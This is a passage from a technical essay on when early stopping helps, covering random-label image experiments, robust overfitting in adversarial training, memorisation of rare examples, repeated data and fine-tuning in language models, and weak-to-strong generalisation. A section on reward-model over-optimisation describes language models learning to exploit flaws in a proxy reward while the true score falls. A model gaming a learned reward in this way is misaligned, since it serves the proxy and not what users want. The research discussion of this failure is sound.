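The training recipe could explain the result, since few people train image networks with a constant step size and squared error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the test with cross-entropy, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a step size that fell during training. They used 6,144 images and five architectures with about 2.7 million weights each, and trained most of them for 2,000 epochs. The networks fitted all the random labels, and their test error levelled off near its lowest value.

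They also varied the optimiser, batch size and step size. This changed the gap between the final and lowest test errors somewhat, but the gap stayed smaller in the large, deep networks than in shallow ones. With one of the residual networks, they tried training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images and random shares of up to 80 per cent. The height of the plateau varied a lot, as expected when fewer examples follow the rule, but test error stayed close to its lowest value until the end of training.

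Using automobiles might have made the task too easy, because a network can store the memorised car labels separately from what it uses to tell cats from dogs. In another control, the random labels were therefore given to cats and dogs instead. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. With squared error, test error then rose visibly for some architectures, though less than in the shallow models. With cross-entropy and altered images, it levelled off again.

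#### What remains uncertain

A network can classify every random label correctly without interpolating the labels. If the label is +1 and the network outputs 0.1, the classification is correct but the squared error is 0.81. At epoch 1,500, the training loss was still positive and slowly falling. The experiments therefore show that fitting the random labels did little harm over a long run, but they can't rule out a later rise in test error.

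Each main experiment also used one training set for all its runs, varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples. The curves therefore don't directly measure variance between training sets, which may have stayed small or may have risen as bias fell by the same amount. The test also counted only wrong answers, so it would not have detected networks becoming over-confident in their remaining mistakes.

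The result is hard to reconcile with Stephenson and Lee's ResNet18, which did better with early stopping at 10 per cent noise. The control with randomly labelled cats and dogs also had about 10 per cent of all its labels wrong, since the random labels were right half the time. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. A standard ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, or about 220 per CIFAR-10 training image, while the networks that needed no early stopping included some with fewer weights per image (about 100) and some with more (about 440). Neither experiment isolates the cause. The number of classes and the training recipes also differed, and the later fall in test error was so slow in Stephenson and Lee's runs that more training might have closed part of the gap.

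A model can also be poor even if its test error doesn't rise late in training. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained kernel models on similar images, some that gained nothing from early stopping predicted worse than others that benefited from it.

### Adversarial training, where stopping clearly helps

A network can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail on images that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Adversarial training defends against such attacks. At each step, the trainer alters the training images, within a small limit, to make the network's loss as high as possible, and then trains the network on the altered images. The "robust error" is the share of images the network gets wrong under attack.

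Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training does serious damage here. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Robust test error dropped to 43.2 per cent soon after the first cut in step size, at epoch 100, and then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They found the same pattern on other datasets:

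| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Lowest robust test error | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These gaps do not depend on using the test set to choose the best epoch. With a smaller network, the team held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop. The robust test error was 46.9 per cent, against 46.7 per cent at the epoch that did best on the test set.

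Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a more elaborate training method, had a reported robust error of 43.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 42.3 per cent by stopping plain adversarial training early, with the same architecture and attack. TRADES did much worse when they trained it to the end.

#### Why other ways of under-fitting did worse

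The gap between the best and final errors was large at every width tested, so making the network smaller did not remove it. Wider networks also generally had lower robust error, both at their best epoch and at the end of training. Direct measurements on ordinary networks had similarly found that longer training raised variance, while greater width eventually lowered it.

A ridge penalty was also a poor substitute for early stopping. At its best strength, it left a robust error of 55.2 per cent at the end of training, compared with 46.9 per cent for early stopping. Penalties strong enough to prevent the late rise in error constrained the network too much. Adding a penalty to early stopping lowered the error only slightly, to 46.4 per cent. In linear regression, a ridge penalty can have nearly the same effect as early stopping, but that result doesn't hold here.

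When the team added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, they no longer saw severe overfitting. The final error averaged 47.1 per cent but varied widely between epochs. The best epoch reached 40.2 per cent, which may be partly luck because it is the lowest point of a noisy test curve. Extra data should reduce variance, so the reduced overfitting fits the classical explanation. But the team did not measure bias or variance, and the paper concludes that neither classical statistics nor newer theory fully explains the overfitting.

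#### Later work

Robust overfitting is still a central failure mode of adversarial training, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), and early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tried a newer optimiser that makes faster progress early on. Several runs still overfitted late in training, and the paper recommends using robust error on a validation set to decide when to stop. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting is much milder when the attack size is limited to 2/255 than when it is limited to 8/255.

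In theory, a close fit might be worse under attack. A regression model that interpolates noisy labels must bend to reach each of them. If the bends are narrow, an ordinary new input will seldom land on one, so the noise does little harm. But an attacker can look for the nearest bend and move the input there. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that models which fit their training data too closely cannot improve at the best possible rate under attack as data accumulate. Its simulations suggest that the best stopping point is considerably earlier for error under attack than for ordinary error, so the best amount of under-fitting for the same data can depend on which error matters.

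### Rare examples may need memorising

Some memorised labels are correct labels for unusual examples, rather than the noise discussed so far, and a network that stops training before fitting them may lose accuracy on similar cases. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that this is a main reason why a close fit can help. Real datasets often have a "long tail" of rare types, such as an unusual breed of cat photographed from above, with perhaps one training example each. The network can't learn a general pattern from one example, so the best it can do is memorise the label and apply it to very similar examples.

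In this theory, an algorithm memorises a training example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. Suppose networks trained with a particular photograph classify it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15 per cent of the time. The difference, 80 percentage points, measures how much they memorised the label. A typical photograph would score close to zero, because networks can learn to predict its label from the rest of the training set.

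The bias-variance decomposition helps to show why under-fitting can increase test error here. Suppose a rare type of example appears in half of all possible training sets, and the right answer is coded as 1 and the wrong one as 0. A network that memorises predicts 1 if the type was in its training set and 0 if not, while an under-fitted network always predicts 0.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
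|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the rare example | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Never fits it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under-fitting removes all the variance, as expected from the classical account, but it also doubles the error. Although the trade-off is real, the best choice in this case is to accept the variance.

Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated how much each training example affected a trained network's accuracy on that example and on each test example. The networks had memorised outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. The paper predicts that limiting training time would interfere with this useful memorisation and reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups, but it does not measure the effect of early stopping.

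*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by training an image network for 300 epochs, with and without a strong penalty designed to prevent memorisation, on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. Accuracy on more common classes improved in some cases but not others. A penalty that strong may block ordinary learning as well as memorisation, so this doesn't show that a modest amount of under-fitting would do as much harm.

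Memorising training examples might also help a model with cases unlike any single one of them. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove that a linear model that memorises rare features separately can predict correctly when those features appear together for the first time. They saw similar behaviour in neural networks on simple artificial data, though it depended on the architecture.

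*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes rare and mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable during training, since each has a label that the other examples don't support. Stopping early leaves both kinds unfitted. Whether that lowers average test error depends on how many of these labels are correct and how often similar cases appear in the test data. Feldman's argument assumes mostly clean labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorisation may do harm when there is a lot of noise, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

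Choosing a stopping time by average validation error can hide a rise in error on rare cases. Suppose 5 per cent of cases belong to rare types. Stopping early raises the error on them from 40 to 60 per cent and lowers the error on the rest from 10 to 8 per cent. The average falls from 11.5 to 10.6 per cent, so a trainer using the average would stop early, although the network now gets most of the rare cases wrong. A trainer who cares about those cases needs enough of them in the validation set to measure their error separately.

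## Language models: repeated data and imperfect training targets

The image networks in the previous section were trained on each example hundreds of times. Language models have usually come much closer to a single pass through their data in pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, and this leaves little opportunity to memorise noise. There is more opportunity when trainers run short of text and repeat it, and in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a model to particular tasks. The training targets in fine-tuning may also be consistently wrong, in which case stopping early can help even if there is no variance between training sets.

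### One pass through the data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is the cross-entropy of its next-token predictions. In a single pass through shuffled text without duplicates, every batch is new to the model. The loss on a batch, measured before the weights change, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss at that moment. The model fits each batch slightly when it trains on it but never trains on it again, so training and test loss stay almost equal.

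Stopping halfway through a single pass also leaves half the data unused. In a running average, for example, the kth measurement moves the estimate 1/k of the way towards its own value. After k measurements, the estimate is unbiased and has variance σ²/k. Stopping after 50 of 100 measurements therefore doubles the variance, whereas stopping early reduced it in the earlier regression examples.

There is an exception if the step size η stays constant, because each new measurement then keeps adding noise. For an estimate that starts at zero, with true value μ, the expected squared error after k steps is

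v + (μ² − v)(1 − η)²ᵏ, where v = ησ²/(2 − η)

This falls throughout training if μ² is larger than v. Stopping early helps only if the signal is weaker than the noise the steps add. People who train language models usually shrink the step size towards the end of a run, which removes most of that noise without discarding data.

A penalty doesn't help much in a single pass either. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, with a weight decay of either 0.1, the standard value, or 1.0. With one pass through the data, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget.

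### Repeating a fixed dataset

Computing power for pre-training is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how to get the lowest loss from a fixed dataset with unlimited computation. They mostly used 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard weight decay, more epochs kept lowering the training loss of a 300-million-parameter model, but its validation loss eventually rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each.

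They then tuned weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Tuned weight decay | Best epochs after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

After tuning, larger models always had lower loss, much as regression with the best ridge penalty avoids the double-descent peak. At every size, the stronger penalty doubled the best number of epochs. Early stopping and penalties are partly interchangeable in linear regression, so it makes sense that a model with a stronger penalty needs less early stopping.

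Each number of epochs was tested in a separate run, with a step size that fell to zero by the end, rather than by stopping one long run at different points. With strong weight decay, the loss fell slowly for most of the run and then quickly near the end, so stopping halfway would have given a poor model.

Lovelace and colleagues found that repetition reverses the effect of strong weight decay. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating data adds a loss of

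P × extra epochs × parameters / unique tokens

and raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. They tested this by training the model size and number of epochs that a fuller version of the formula recommended for each setting. With 250 million unique tokens and the largest budget they tried for that dataset, strong weight decay lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 23.1 to 20.3. With 500 million tokens and a budget near the predicted break-even point, standard weight decay was slightly better, at 18.5 against 18.8. The penalty therefore costs something in a single pass and pays for itself only when the model reuses its data heavily.

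Changing how the text looks on each pass also hurts when there are few passes and helps when there are many. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, randomly varied how they split the text into tokens, so that a repeated passage seldom looked exactly the same. This raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte with one epoch and 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.022 with eight epochs and 0.154 with 16. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines weight decay with hiding some input tokens, and reports that this makes better use of a limited dataset.

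#### How many epochs are too many?

The best number of epochs depends on how much unique text there is for each parameter. Chai and Xiong trained models without weight decay on 1 billion unique tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, while one with 2 billion parameters reached it after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number of epochs stayed close to four.

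Training on repeated text gave a higher loss than training on the same amount of fresh text. The difference was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra epochs times parameters divided by unique tokens. For five epochs on 1 billion unique tokens, this is about 0.002 for a model with 30 million parameters and 0.025 for one with 300 million. A second epoch was nearly as valuable as fresh text, so stopping after one pass when data is short misses a large improvement.

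The gap between a model's loss on text it has seen and its loss on new text is a poor guide to when to stop training. Chai and Xiong trained some models on each portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next. This nearly closed the gap, but the loss on new text was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the repeats were spaced out.

### How much of the gain comes from lower variance

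None of these experiments measured variance by training on many independent datasets. But Kim and colleagues did train ensembles, which make it possible to calculate one part of the variance. Their results with 200 million tokens were:

| Method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and epochs | 3.75 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay (estimate) | 3.43 |
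| Unlimited 300-million-parameter models, same settings (estimate) | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging (estimate) | 3.27 |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size (estimate) | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues averaged the models' log-probabilities and rescaled them, the form of averaging that removes the variance term for cross-entropy. The models trained on the same text and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, rather than using one with the same settings, lowers the estimated loss by 0.23, which is the variance due to starting weights and data order. They extrapolate that the loss with unlimited data would be about 1.9. If that is right, this variance is about a seventh of the single model's avoidable loss.

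The losses of individual runs did not show this, because their standard deviation was only 0.008. Separately trained models performed about equally well overall but made different predictions. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of varying both. If the two sources contributed separately, they could not each account for most of the benefit, so much of the variance must come from their interaction.

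The best settings for an ensemble provide stronger evidence for the bias-variance explanation. Because averaging removes some of the variance, the members of an ensemble should fit the training data more closely than a single model should. Kim and colleagues found that the best members usually trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. For models with 300 million parameters, these settings lowered the estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27. The best weight decay was still 0.8, eight times the standard value. Variance due to the choice of training text, which averaging these members cannot remove, could explain why a strong penalty still helped, but nobody measured that variance.

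It is harder to say how much of the improvement from 3.75 to 3.43 came from lower variance. Stronger weight decay changes the whole course of training and makes more epochs worthwhile, so it may also have reduced bias.

A single model can keep most of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the original data mixed with text generated by eight models of that size. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble.

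### How many epochs to fine-tune

Fine-tuning datasets are small, and trainers commonly go through them more than once. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied four datasets from business customers and found that validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Further training did not improve answer quality, as scored by an automated judge for each task, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding examples lowered the loss but did not raise the best number of epochs much above two.

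Every training answer in these datasets had passed the task's evaluation, so wrong answers are unlikely to have caused the overfitting. But a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the dataset contains only one of them, so the choice of wording acts as label noise.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether validation loss is a good guide to when to stop training. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that choosing the saved model with the lowest validation loss gave task scores 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points below those of the final model. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), validation loss on one set of coding problems fell from 0.409 after one epoch to 0.389 after two, then rose to 0.501 after five. The model at the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best of those tested at solving problems within 100 attempts.

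The largest conflict appears in models that learn to write out long chains of reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied how often each example appeared. On difficult mathematics and science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B averaged 17 per cent after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 39 per cent after 32 epochs on 1,600. After the 32 epochs, it predicted essentially every token of its training answers correctly, and its validation loss had risen substantially.

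Lower variance is an unlikely explanation, since training on fewer examples would normally make a model more sensitive to which examples it sees. Part of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. They completed 24 per cent of answers after one epoch and about 89 per cent after 32. Validation loss also differs from the test score because it penalises a model for giving low probability to one particular written solution, even if the model would reach the right answer in different words.

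Too much repetition can still lower performance. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 29 per cent after eight epochs and 12 per cent after 128, with the same number of training steps. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs only until the model has memorised its training answers, but this smaller model's score had already peaked by then.

### Variation between answers from one model

A trained language model can give different answers to the same question because it samples each token from its predicted probabilities. After 32 epochs, Olmo3-7B was right in 39 per cent of attempts on average, but it solved 74 per cent of the problems at least once in four or 16 attempts. This spread comes from sampling, whereas the variance in the bias-variance decomposition concerns how the predicted probabilities would change if the model were trained again.

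Let p be the probability that a trained model answers a question correctly, and score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If we train a model at random and then draw one answer from it, the variance of the score is

E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term is the variation among one model's answers, and the second is the variation between trained models. If every training run gives p = 0.4, the terms are 0.24 and 0. If 40 per cent of runs give p = 1 and the rest give p = 0, the terms are 0 and 0.24. Always choosing the most likely token would make each model's answers repeatable, but separately trained models could still disagree. A majority vote among many answers from one model also leaves that model's training errors in place.

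### Targets that are wrong in a consistent way

So far, the noise in the training labels has been random. Suppose instead that the people who score answers for a training set consistently favour long ones, although length has no value to users. With more examples scored by the same people, the model would learn that preference more precisely.

In a small example, a model learns two weights. The weight on accuracy should be 1, and the weight on length should be 0. The training scores have no random noise, but they imply weights of 1 and 0.5. Both weights start at zero. Each step closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap for accuracy and 1 per cent for length. If the two features are independent and equally variable, the squared error against what users want is

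0.9²ᵗ + 0.25(1 − 0.99ᵗ)²

| Steps | Error in accuracy weight | Error in length weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.002 | 0.124 |
| 26 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Convergence | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Stopping at step 26 gives an error 93 per cent lower than training to the end. With unlimited data, every training set would give the same weights at every step, so the variance is zero. The error is therefore all bias, measured against what users want, and early stopping keeps that bias small.

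The benefit of stopping early depends on the model learning the useful part first. If it learned length ten times faster than accuracy, the total error would fall until convergence, and stopping early would leave it higher. In either case, a validation set scored by the same people could not be used to find the best stopping time, because the error against their scores falls throughout training. Finding that time requires some measurement of what users actually want.

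### Over-optimising a learned reward

The problem of imperfect training targets arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

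One of their methods draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the resulting distribution of answers and the original one. The gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, it would peak at 2.5 when d is 5 and fall back to zero when d is 10. Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation.

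With one fixed reward model, a flaw in its scores is a systematic error, because a language model trained on a different set of prompts would learn to exploit the same flaw. But if we also retrained the reward model with new comparisons and new starting weights, some of its flaws would change, and those would count as variance.

Ensembles of reward models help to separate errors that differ between the models from errors they share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest of their scores. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation when the combined score was used to choose the best of n answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models sometimes made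 the same mistake. Combining reward models cannot correct a shared error, but stopping the optimisation early can limit the damage.

Methods that filter out random noise have the same limitation. Litman and Guo's optimiser changes a weight only if the examples in a batch agree enough on the direction. They also tested it on preference training with noisy labels, where it improved the results and kept the model about three times closer to its starting point. However, if every labeller has the same wrong preference, the examples agree, and the optimiser would let the model learn that preference.

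### A strong student with a weak teacher

A weaker model can also be a source of consistently wrong targets. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models often did better than the weak ones. Kopiczko and colleagues note that a strong model trained this way can overtake the weak one at first and then get worse with prolonged training.

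*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this in a model where the bias and variance can be calculated. The teacher and the student are both two-layer networks with a random, fixed hidden layer. The teacher has a limited number of hidden neurons and learns from unlimited correct data, so all its errors come from its limited size. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero, and learns the teacher's predictions by gradient descent, also with unlimited data.

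They average over the random hidden layers that the teacher might have had. Suppose the correct function lies along a single direction of strength s and has a mean square of 1. On average, the teacher captures a fraction s/(s + ν) of it, where ν gets smaller as the teacher gets wider. This is the same shrinkage as ridge regression with penalty ν. If e is the fraction that the average teacher misses, the student's squared bias at training time t is

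(e + (1 − e)exp(−st))²

The student's bias term falls from 1 to e² during training, while its variance rises from zero to e(1 − e) as it learns the errors that depend on the teacher's particular neurons. At the end of training, the two add up to e, which is the teacher's own error.

The variance rises late because much of it lies in weak directions, which the student learns slowly. For illustration, let e = 0.1 and s = 1, and suppose that all the variance lies in directions 100 times weaker than the one that matters:

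| Training time | Squared bias | Variance | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| End | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The best student has about a ninth of its teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette describe the best stopping time as the point where bias and variance are equal, but in this example it comes much earlier. Error is lowest when variance starts to rise faster than bias falls.

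No stopping time can bring the student's error below the square of the teacher's, which is 0.01 here. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student stopped at the right time can come within a constant factor of this limit when the correct function has a single level of complexity and the teacher is wide enough to learn it. A function with several components may need a different stopping time for each, which can raise the lowest achievable error. If the teacher is too small to represent a component at all, the student cannot recover it. The calculations for realistic activation functions assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and simulations matched these calculations closely. The calculations do not cover networks that learn new features, as language models do.

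An experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues suggests that more data from a weak teacher can also do harm. They trained Olmo3-7B for 32 epochs on solutions written by a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters. Olmo3-7B solved 54 per cent of the test problems at least once in several attempts when trained on 200 solutions, but 49.5 per cent when trained on 800. With a teacher of 8 billion parameters, the same increase in data raised the share from 51 to 63 per cent. More examples should reduce variance between training sets, so the decline with the weak teacher looks more like the student learning the teacher's systematic errors. However, the decline is small for a test with so few problems, and the larger dataset also involved four times as many training steps.

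#### When the same error is bias or variance

In the random-feature model, a student trained to the end has an error of 0.10. How much of that is variance depends on what we imagine drawing again:

| What varies | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, with one fixed teacher | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The teacher's random neurons | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With one fixed teacher and unlimited data, the student learns the same function every time, so all of its error is bias. Early stopping then helps by reducing bias, as it did in the example of the labellers who favoured long answers. If we instead average over teachers, most of the same error is variance, and early stopping helps in the classical way, by reducing variance. The labellers' preference could also become variance if it differed between groups. If half the groups favoured long answers and the other half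 favoured short ones equally strongly, the errors would average to zero.

The second definition is more useful to someone who can obtain more teachers. Averaging the predictions of nine independently drawn teachers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01, so even a student trained to the end would have an error of 0.02. The other 0.01 of that error is squared bias, which comes from the teachers' limited size, and averaging more teachers of the same size would not reduce it.
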